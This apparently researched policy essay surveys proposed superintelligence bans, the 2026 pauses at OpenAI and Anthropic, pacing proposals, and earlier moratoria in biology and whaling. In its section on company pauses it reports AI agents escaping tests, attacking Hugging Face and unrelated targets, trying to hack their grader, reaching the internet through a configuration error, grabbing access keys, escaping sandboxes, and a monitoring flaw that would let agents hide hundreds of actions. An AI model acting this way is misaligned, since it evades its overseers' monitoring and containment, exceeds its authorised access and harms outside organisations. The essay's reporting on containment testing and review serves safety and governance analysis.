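Sanders announced his earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez in March 2026. It would forbid building or upgrading data centres used for AI at scale, as well as sites that draw more than 20 megawatts and have the dense server racks or liquid cooling that AI chips typically need.

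Congress couldn't end this moratorium just by passing a safety law. New legislation would also have to deal with jobs, wealth and the effects of data centres on their neighbours:

- The government would have to approve AI products before release, to ensure they were safe and effective and didn't threaten privacy, working families or the future of humanity.
- Workers would have to share in the gains from AI, and the government would need policies to prevent AI from displacing them.
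- New data centres could not raise consumers' electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies, and would have to create union jobs.
- Affected communities would have to be able to reject a data centre.

One of the new laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium. If Congress met every other condition but left out that provision, builders would still have to wait.

Most of these conditions are unrelated to alignment. The moratorium would continue if a company's AI took people's jobs, even if the company proved that the AI was perfectly safe. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, the announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez cited government surveillance, sexual deepfakes and rising electricity bills. The bill's findings also mention extinction and quote both the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement.

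A later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of the conditions, even though they look strict. The conditions would matter mainly for political reasons, since legislators who wanted to restart construction would have to explain which promises they were dropping.

The bill would also do little to produce evidence about whether AI had become safe. The Secretary of Energy would publish quarterly reports on each data centre's finances, water use, noise and wages, among other things, but the reports would not have to cover what the models inside can do. Developers could go on training models in existing data centres, and better algorithms would let them do more with the same chips. The bill would therefore slow AI development rather than halt it.

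From the day the construction bill became law, the United States would stop exporting chips for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws. Hardly any country has laws that guarantee workers a share of the wealth from AI, so the export ban would initially cover most of the world.

### Sobel's bill in Britain

Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, drafted the bill that Sobel introduced. The draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines superintelligence without comparing AI with people, as a system that could seriously damage national security because it can neutralise, evade or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police.

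This definition depends on what a system could do, so an aligned superintelligence would still be illegal if it had the power to defeat the state. Developers couldn't defend themselves by showing that they meant to benefit people or had followed a safety code. A court deciding whether they had been reckless could give them credit for extra precautions against creating a superintelligence, but not for precautions meant to make one safe. Researchers who solved alignment would therefore have no legal way to use the result, though a judge could consider their efforts to limit the risk when sentencing them.

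The draft has no clause for lifting the ban or reviewing whether it is still needed. That seems deliberate, because the lesser powers do have time limits. A minister could order a company to stop a dangerous activity for up to six months, and could renew the order only after reviewing it and explaining the reasons to Parliament. The government would also have to reassess its safety precautions for developers at least every six months.

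Parliament could still repeal the whole act by a simple majority. A ban in the United States would be harder to undo, because the president could veto a repeal and a minority of senators can usually block one. The British draft has harsher penalties, however. Individuals could go to prison for life, and companies could be fined £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. Courts would also have the offending models destroyed.

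### How much of today's research Britain would ban

The draft would restrict work well short of superintelligence. It lists four "precursor skills": hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technologies, each without meaningful human direction. Anyone who deliberately tried to materially improve one of these skills would be treated as helping to develop superintelligence. A more capable general-purpose model is likely to be better at several of them, so a developer could hardly train one without risking prosecution. The ban could therefore halt progress at the frontier even without a compute threshold.

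Automated AI research would carry the same penalties as building a superintelligence. The draft defines it as AI systems doing a substantial part of the research and materially influencing its aims or methods, without a person approving each important stage in advance. Safety research is not exempt. In Anthropic's August experiment, agents devised and tested their own ways to correct misbehaviour in other models. If the experiment had been run in Britain under this draft, the researchers might have faced life imprisonment. They could probably have avoided this by approving the agents' plans at every stage, but the work would have been much slower.

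Including this research in the ban makes sense for people who fear recursive self-improvement, since agents that improve safety training might also improve everything else. But people who expect AI to help solve alignment would lose one of their best hopes of solving it. The draft has no restart condition that the research could help meet, so its plan doesn't depend on that work.

The ban would apply only to work done in Britain or directed from there. Most leading developers are American, but Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Managers there could be liable for setting the technical aims of a training run, even if the run used chips in another country. Ministers would also have to seek a worldwide treaty and hold an international meeting on the risks at least twice a year.

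Sobel's bill has little chance of passing. It is a private member's bill, introduced by a backbencher rather than the government. Such bills usually fail but can raise awareness of an issue, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). Sobel wants superintelligence on the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. He says that more than 125 parliamentarians support ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI, but they might not all vote for this ban.

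Sobel and ControlAI had earlier tried a more modest measure. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* would have let ministers shut down data centres as a last resort during an AI emergency, and more than ten MPs from several parties backed it. Ministers could use this power only after something had started to go wrong, whereas the bill would make it illegal to develop AI to that point.

### A ban for twenty years or for good

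ControlAI's 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, aimed to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for about 20 years. The 2026 draft sets no time limit, but this doesn't necessarily mean the group has changed its mind about how long a ban should last. Campaigners might want 20 years and still prefer a law without an end date, because they wouldn't have to win another vote to keep it.

Legislators have let some fixed-term bans expire and made others permanent. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, then let the ban lapse in 2004. In 1998 it passed a three-year moratorium on taxing internet access, which it extended repeatedly and made permanent in 2016. A 20-year ban on superintelligence could also expire or become permanent. It would lapse unless a majority voted to renew it, perhaps after two decades without a disaster to remind people why they had wanted the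 ban.

A twenty-year term would be longer than most of the delays in Bostrom's table, but it might be too short for MIRI, which thinks alignment could take several decades. It would at least force legislators to look at the evidence again, though like any fixed term, it could expire before alignment is solved.

Some of the arguments for the American bill suit a temporary halt better than a permanent one. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI who supports the bill, told the Associated Press that superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong", as the Los Angeles Times reported. If it could go extremely right, people have a reason to keep the option of building it later. Sanders's office also says the bill would hold companies to their own promises, citing earlier commitments by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their technology outran their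 safeguards. But a promise to wait for better safeguards allows work to resume once those safeguards exist.

### Objections and the sponsors' replies

The most common objection to a national ban is that another country will build superintelligence first. President Trump made this argument at the United Nations the day before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he said, and added that the United States was far ahead of China and would stay ahead. He also repeated his opposition to what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

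Sanders replied to this kind of argument by urging Trump to agree on limits on AI with China's president, Xi Jinping, including a ban on superintelligence. The bill would direct the government to seek such agreements and to use export controls against countries that might build superintelligence. But the American ban and pause would begin at once, without waiting for other countries.

Casar acknowledged that some people in the technology industry object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. He answered that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on each company's own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument for making rules compulsory, but it doesn't address what happens if China continues developing AI.

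He also cites the Cold War as a precedent for international agreements, and history partly supports him. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, three years before countries signed a treaty banning them, so one country can stop first and help persuade others. But the Soviet Union signed the treaty and secretly expanded its programme. The precedent is more encouraging if a superintelligence would be as dangerous to its makers as to their enemies, because a country that stopped first would then give up less.

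Another objection is that a ban would deprive people of AI's benefits. Casar replied that the bill wouldn't pause all AI, and said he was excited about AI's potential for medical breakthroughs. Specialised medical systems could continue if they stayed below the compute threshold. His reply is a fair defence of the pause, but it doesn't answer Bostrom's objection to a permanent ban, because Bostrom expects the greatest medical benefits to come from superintelligence.

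Some people who share the sponsors' fears think the bill goes too far. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". He had earlier called for a deal between Trump and Xi that each country could verify and enforce. Such a deal would address the worry about China better than a ban in one country, but it might take years, and American companies could continue their work in the meantime.

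The Sanders and Casar bill is still in committee and will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. The sponsors could reintroduce it, but it comes from the progressive wing of the Democratic Party, and other Democrats have proposed regulation instead. Even if both chambers passed it, Trump could veto it, and Congress would need two-thirds majorities to override him. Unless he changed his mind, supporters would probably have to wait until a new president took office in 2029.

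## Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026: who decided when to restart

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their own work in 2026, and each time the company itself kept the authority to decide when to restart. No government has yet ordered a halt to frontier AI development.

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a large group of AI agents when they escaped the test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the program grading them. The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage. But Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable group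 with the same faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The table lists the halts at both companies in the months that followed.

| Halt | What stopped | How long | What the company published |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | A short announcement on 18 August |
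| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | A post in September |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | A report on its containment tests, three weeks after restarting |
| Anthropic, summer | External cybersecurity evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks | A post on 31 August |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, until January | Amodei's essay of 30 November, before any restart |

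### How OpenAI decided it could resume

In August OpenAI said that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models improve. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, for two weeks on models it meant to release. It used the time to strengthen its research environments and monitor more of what happened in them. OpenAI later wrote in a post, *Path to Astra*, that it had restarted its largest run on 28 August.

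Just over three weeks later, a research model exploited a configuration error and got limited access to the internet. Either the August repairs missed the error or somebody introduced it afterwards, and either way the environments were less secure than OpenAI had thought when it restarted. The company contained the incident and began its second halt on 20 September. The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* adds that the halt came amid reports of other agents out of control. Some agents collecting data from American government websites had exceeded their tasks and found developers' access keys on the Department of Education's site.

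Before ending this halt, OpenAI cut its research environments off from the internet and had teams of agents try to break out of them. The agents escaped from sandboxes (sealed environments for running code), moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate between tasks meant to be isolated, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much web software uses. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* reports that Brotli's developers had fixed the cause in February, before anyone knew it was dangerous, but hadn't released the new version. OpenAI repaired the flaws, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training on 1 October.

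This was a sensible way to test containment, because agents either get out or they don't. But OpenAI reported only that it had found no easy way for agents to get online while hiding what they were doing. There might still be a difficult route, or an easy one that the monitors would notice only after the agent was out. OpenAI used its strongest models to look for weaknesses, but the models it trained afterward may be better at finding them.

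The tests were also about whether a model could escape, and gave OpenAI little evidence about whether it would try. It was reasonable to ask whether a model could escape before restarting training. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that models in development may not have finished their safety training, so developers can't rely on their good behaviour. But that question is much easier than the one PauseAI and MIRI want answered, which is whether people could safely live with the finished system.

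OpenAI published its account on 23 October, 22 days after it had resumed, so outsiders had no chance to object beforehand. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, published a summary of their review of OpenAI's monitoring. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

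According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each organisation sent one researcher, who was escorted on site and used a device that never left the building. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The review assessed the monitoring system as it stood in July, so even the full report couldn't have shown whether the October restart was justified.

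### Why outsiders can't check Anthropic's delay

Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests. Amodei considers these incidents similar to OpenAI's but less severe. Anthropic's post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, reported the halt to evaluations and training environments shown in the table.

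The later delay to pretraining is different because, according to Amodei, neither an incident nor a credible concern about one prompted it. He wanted better alignment and better protection for the new model's weights. In The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), he credits the delay with helping staff find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and similar work over several months, and was moving more than 100 others. The company had also begun requiring tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

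If Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress by January, it will wait longer. That is a restart condition of a sort, but only Anthropic can say how much progress would be enough. The figure of 18,000 issues doesn't help much in judging that progress, because nobody outside the company knows how many were serious or how many remain.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* questions whether outsiders can tell that the delay happened. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see training begin. The best evidence is a document Anthropic filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public, in which it told investors that it had delayed a new base model by more than a month. False statements in such a document carry legal risks, so Anthropic probably did delay something. But it kept releasing products, including two new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began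 trading. It has since paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

### Promises to pause

Three years earlier, *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), proposed a stricter procedure. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops training and deploying it and any similar models. Other developers are notified and do the same, and all of them stop publishing related research. They may resume after someone has analysed the problem and they have met a safety threshold. Alaga and Schuett suggest setting this threshold higher than the one that triggered the pause, so that a developer can't resume by adjusting a model until it barely passes the test it failed.

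Alaga and Schuett left the threshold undefined but described four ways to decide when developers had reached it. Developers could each judge for themselves, or sign a contract and judge together. They could all hire the same auditor and wait for its permission, or a new law could leave the decision to a regulator, advised by an auditor. Alaga and Schuett liked the first option least, because nobody would monitor or enforce it, and thought the shared auditor was close to the best compromise between what would protect the public and what companies might accept. They admitted that companies might not want to give one auditor so much power, and that an agreement between competitors to pause could break antitrust law.

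The pauses of 2026 were closest to the first option, but they were not coordinated. OpenAI and Anthropic each reacted to their own incidents, and neither had any power over the rest of the industry. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), at about the time Anthropic was postponing its next model.

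Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards, but Anthropic removed the pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company is under the most pressure to cut corners when its rivals are close behind, so this exception covers the cases where the pledge would have mattered most. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the exception might apply nearly all the time. Anthropic postponed pretraining anyway, though no rule required it to.

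In June both companies had asked for a way to slow down together. Scientific American reported that Anthropic wanted AI companies, itself included, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began building their own successors. Anthropic wrote that a meaningful pause would need several well-funded laboratories in more than one country. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes that passage as a proposal for a very complex kind of arms control. A few days later OpenAI called for an international body that could slow frontier development when needed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* (2026).

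Anthropic's offer drew criticism. The blogger manton (2026), in *Anthropic self-improvement, pause*, pointed out that a pause would be convenient for a company with billions of dollars coming in, because its competitors would stand still while it kept earning. Tech Trenches called the offer "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival would always refuse.

In September OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case for the October restart might have included the claims that agents couldn't leave their environment, that monitors would detect it if they tried, and that staff could shut them down in time, with test results for each. A reviewer could then look for the weakest claim and reject the whole case if that claim failed. OpenAI's account of its containment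 tests covers some of the same points, but no reviewer had the power to reject it.

### Amodei's speed limit

Under Amodei's version of pacing, companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. His September essay proposed three steps towards this. Companies would let evaluators work on-site with access similar to an employee's, companies in democracies would agree on common standards and limits, and governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states.

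Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could learn little about alignment from models that weak. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Present models are much more informative, and he believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. His position is close to the 2023 case for a surgical pause, except that he would slow development at the dangerous stage, while others would stop it.

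In his second essay, on 30 November, he set out five principles for a law covering companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it, using it internally or releasing it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and evaluators would work inside the companies. A waiting period would slow recursive self-improvement, and safety standards would rise with a model's capabilities.

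The last principle makes pacing look more like a conditional halt, because a regulator could block the training of any model that didn't meet the standard for its level. If no company could meet the standard for the next level, work there would stop until one could. This resembles the Existential Risk Observatory's conditional treaty. How much pacing differed from a pause would depend on how strict the standards were.

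During a waiting period of 60 to 90 days after training, nobody could use a much more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones. An agency could make the wait substantially longer, but if it did nothing, the wait would end. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Amodei compared the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running out of control. He doesn't think AI can yet build its successor without human involvement, but it may be able to soon, and people would need time to study each new model before it helped to build the next.

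Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days as an experiment and says it may lengthen the wait over time. Work on safety and security is exempt. The company itself decides what counts as safety work, and the line is hard to draw, as it is with MIRI's limits on research.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) calculated in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that this would cause a total delay of 84 days if AI needed six more generations to get beyond Anthropic's control and nobody made any progress during the waits.

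The total delay may be less than 84 days. The Straits Times reported that METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If researchers lost all of that help during each wait, progress would roughly halve, and six waits would delay them by about 42 days. The delay would be even shorter because they could keep using the previous model. With progress halved, six waits of 60 to 90 days would add six to nine months, less than the year or two Amodei hopes for. The waits would slow progress more if AI did most of the research and the newest model was much better at it than the previous one.

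Somebody would also have to check that companies observed the wait, and Amodei relies on embedded evaluators to verify such commitments. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices. Zvi praises both companies for letting evaluators in, but doubts that the evaluators get as much access as an employee, because companies have trade secrets to protect. OpenAI's pilot included escorts and redactions, which suggests he is right.

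### OpenAI's limit on how far AI can outstrip people

A few hours after Amodei published his second essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published one of their own. They want a limit on how intelligent superintelligence can become relative to people. The limit could rise as safety techniques improved and people became more capable, but developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold. According to the Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), Altman and Brockman's reason is that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if people couldn't understand it.

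This goes further than Amodei's proposal in that a developer could solve alignment and still have to stop. That position is much closer to Stop AI's than one would expect from OpenAI. Altman and Brockman also write that the company would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. PauseAI's proposal contains a similar "never", but PauseAI wants companies to stop first, while OpenAI considers it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

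OpenAI suggests measuring the thresholds by combining perplexity with other evaluations. Perplexity reflects how well a model predicts the next word of a text, and a lower score is better. A model that always gives the correct word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words. If that probability is always one in two, the perplexity is 2.

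Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* lists several problems with using perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts words, to measure how far AI exceeds people. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses the gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code. It is also unclear how perplexity would show how far a system exceeds people at persuading, planning or inventing things.

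The proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Altman says society will have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). But the essay relies on shared industry standards and gives governments no particular role. Amodei thinks self-regulation isn't enough and wants a law, though he welcomed OpenAI's measure as a step towards a common yardstick.

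### Pacing too little, or too much

Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After the September essay, he thought Amodei was suggesting 50 km/h. After the second essay, he thought 85 was more accurate. Häggström himself wants the driver to stop. He objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer waits unless competitors do the same. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do. He sides with people who want companies to "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness", or SURA. Scott Alexander has argued against this position, while Zvi and the programmer Vitalik Buterin have defended it.

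Representative Casar also thinks slowing down is insufficient, and he answered Amodei's essay by promoting his own bill. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes him as writing that blog posts are nice but laws are better. Amodei would presumably agree that laws are better, since he wants one too.

Amodei gives three reasons for not stopping: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they couldn't. Zvi points out that only the first reason depends on who else stops. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone, and suspects he wouldn't. He also says Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks AI can be safe or how Anthropic would find out if it couldn't be. The promise to stop would mean more if Anthropic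 said in advance what evidence would make it stop.

The argument about stopping alone depends on what competitors would do. If they carried on at the same speed, Anthropic's absence might delay a catastrophe only slightly, and the company would lose its influence. But Amodei offers some evidence that competitors follow Anthropic's lead. He tells new recruits to inform the companies they turned down about the responsible practice that attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies nearly always become more interested in it. OpenAI also matched Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. However, accepting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up the race, and it is doubtful that a company would copy a rival that had left the market to it.

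Some people in the industry think even pacing goes too far. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, called Amodei's essay the smartest version of a very dangerous idea. He objects that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but none about aligning the officials who would have the power to shut it down. He also expects big companies with many lawyers to shape the rules and keep competitors out.

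The second complaint is weaker than it looks, because Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. He would also let states pass stricter laws and keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, which a company that only wanted protection wouldn't ask for. Still, a start-up that caught up with the leaders would become subject to all of the rules at once. The worry about officials is harder to dismiss. Zvi concedes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, his reply to opponents of an earlier open letter on pacing, that any deliberate path through this period gives some group of people power over everyone's future. He thinks the danger from AI makes that necessary, and that people should work out the best way to do it.

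### Lessons for a global halt

The pauses show that a leading company can stop some of its most important work at short notice and survive. OpenAI said the September halt put it at a real competitive disadvantage, but it was training again within two weeks. The pauses also show that developers can use the time well, at least on security. In 11 days OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws, and a longer halt would probably have turned up more. Pauses are less promising for alignment, because researchers often can't tell whether they have changed a model's goals, whereas they can tell when they have closed a route to the internet.

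A pause inside one company is very little evidence about whether countries could check on one another. A manager can see whether her own staff have stopped a training run. OpenAI complains that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow similar standards, even though most of its main competitors are in the same country and subject to the same courts. Inspectors enforcing a treaty between the United States and China would have far less information, unless the companies or governments gave them the kind of access MIRI proposes.

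The pauses were also too short to test the main objections to a long halt. In 11 days, or even six weeks, algorithms hardly improve and few researchers leave for other countries. A short pause also doesn't require anyone to decide whether to bring back a technology that has been off limits for twenty years.

OpenAI's quick restarts are weak evidence against Bostrom's fear that people would be unable to end a halt. OpenAI had a strong reason to resume because it was losing ground to its rivals every day it waited. An international agency would have no rivals and might never feel that pressure. The restarts are better evidence for the opposite worry, that those who lose out from a halt will be tempted to end it too soon. After its first pause, OpenAI judged its environments secure enough to restart its largest run, and within a month one of its models had reached the internet.

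## Earlier moratoria: genetic engineering, gain-of-function research and whaling

The company pauses of 2026 lasted days or weeks, so they are little help in judging whether a halt of several years would ever end. Halts in other fields have lasted longer. In 1974 biologists stopped some of their own genetic engineering experiments. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission (IWC) voted to stop commercial whaling, and in 2014 the US government stopped funding some research that could make viruses more dangerous. All three halts began with some prospect of ending. The biologists' halt was mostly over within seven months. The pause in funding for virus research ended after three years but returned in a wider form in 2025, and the whaling ban is still in force.

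| Halt | What stopped | Who could lift it | On what evidence | If nobody decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Two types of experiment, worldwide | The scientists observing it | A better evaluation of the hazards, or ways to stop the new molecules spreading | The request stood, but no law prevented anyone from resuming |
| Commercial whaling, 1982 | All commercial catches by members that hadn't objected | Three-quarters of the members voting | "Best scientific advice", with no stated threshold | Catch limits stayed at zero |
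| Gain-of-function research, 2014 | New federal funding for work on three kinds of virus | The US government | None, only a new policy | The pause continued |
| Gain-of-function research, 2025 | Federally funded work on a much wider range of pathogens | The US government | None, only a new policy and the means to apply it | The suspension continued |

### Biologists who halted their own work

By 1973 biologists could cut DNA out of one organism and join it to DNA from another. They grew the result, called recombinant DNA, in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Some worried that a laboratory strain carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape and spread. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter to the journal Science, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance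 to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria.

The halt would last until either somebody had evaluated the hazards better or there were adequate ways to keep the new molecules from spreading. The letter's eleven signatories admitted that nobody had demonstrated any of the risks. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the halt, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

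The following February, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, to decide whether to end the moratorium. They agreed that most of the work should resume, though they hadn't established that it was safe. In the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg and four colleagues wrote that estimates of the risk would at first be based on intuition. Nobody knew, for instance, whether bacteria carrying animal genes could infect animals.

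The participants relied on the letter's second alternative instead. They had realised they could create strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory, which might make the experiments safer by many orders of magnitude. They combined these strains with physical barriers and sorted experiments into four levels of risk. At the lowest level, researchers had to wear lab coats and not eat in the laboratory. At the highest, they needed air locks, showers on the way out, and filters or incinerators for the exhaust air. Experiments with genes for toxins or DNA from highly dangerous pathogens stayed on hold, because the participants didn't trust any existing facility to contain them.

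The feeble bacteria didn't exist yet, but participants at the conference expected them soon. Experiments that depended on them had to wait. The microbiologist Roy Curtiss then took more than a year to produce a strain that met the requirements. It can be reasonable to plan a restart around a safeguard nobody has built, as long as the dangerous work waits for it.

In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of this research, issued guidelines modelled on the Asilomar scheme. It began to relax them in 1978, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments. By then it had much better evidence about the risks than the scientists at Asilomar had. In one study, NIH researchers put the DNA of a mouse virus into weakened *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. The bacteria infected hardly any of the mice, although the virus itself infects mice easily.

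The 1974 letter had asked scientists to put off this type of experiment, so they couldn't have got the evidence while the halt lasted. Dean Ball raises the same problem with a ban on superintelligence. The biologists could solve it because they had a laboratory they trusted to contain the bacteria if the result was bad.

Scientists could set the terms of the restart mainly because they had called the halt themselves. No law enforced the halt, and it would have collapsed if the scientists observing it had stopped agreeing to it. Several of the signatories were already working with recombinant DNA, and hardly anyone outside the field could judge the hazards. The conference organisers also limited the agenda to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people. Microbiologists could make real progress on containment in a few days, but they had no special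 authority on whether people should be genetically altered.

The public did get a say later. In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier genetic engineering experiments at Harvard and MIT while a panel of residents studied them. The panel recommended letting the work go ahead with extra safeguards, and the council agreed early in 1977. The residents took longer than the scientists at Asilomar but reached much the same conclusion.

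No recombinant organism has caused the kind of epidemic that Berg and his colleagues feared. This doesn't show that the scientists at Asilomar had good grounds for confidence in 1975, and they didn't claim to have any. They took a risk because they thought careful work would teach them more than further waiting, and they turned out to be right.

Their rules lasted far longer than the halt. Nearly fifty years later, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing the guidelines with a policy that would cover all biohazards and reduce paperwork for low-risk research.

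### A pause that a new policy could end

Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily. Scientists do it to learn which natural strains to watch for and to prepare vaccines. In October 2014, after accidents in American laboratories, the US government paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more easily transmitted between them. Under *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (2014), the government asked researchers who already had funding only to consider stopping, and the head of an agency could exempt urgent work.

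The pause would end when the government adopted a new policy on such research. Officials didn't have to find that the experiments were safe or that the risk was below a set level. They expected the policy to take about nine months, but it took more than three years.

Advisers studied the risks and benefits of the research during the pause. In December 2017, the Department of Health and Human Services said that adopting its new framework lifted the pause. It didn't claim that the research as a whole had turned out to be safe. Under the framework, a panel would consider each proposal's benefits, risks and safeguards before the department decided whether to fund it.

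The restart condition was therefore a procedure. A good argument for this is that the danger varies so much between experiments that no single finding could cover them all. But a review depends on the reviewers' judgement, and it can't help with experiments that never reach them. NIH later reported that the panel had reviewed two proposals. Perhaps few laboratories wanted to do such work, or perhaps the framework missed most of it. According to the libertarian magazine Reason (2025), critics have long argued that the government's policies failed to restrict the most dangerous experiments. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reported at the time that even some experts who welcomed the restart thought it left important questions open, such as how to publish the results responsibly.

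The Biden administration's new rules on gain-of-function research were due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* describes how President Trump ordered officials on 5 May to revise or replace them. He also ordered a suspension of federally funded "dangerous" gain-of-function research, at least until a new policy was ready. The White House order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), gave officials 120 days to produce the new policy, but they took 441. The order mentions COVID-19 as a warning and cites no new laboratory findings.

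The new *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, published in July 2026, divides the suspended research in two. It prohibits federal funding for experiments with a substantial risk of any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or recreating an extinct one, if the consequences for society could be serious. It states that nobody should do such research "in any circumstance". Researchers can still get funding for work that might have one of these outcomes, but only after an independent body has checked it for signs that it belongs in the prohibited group.

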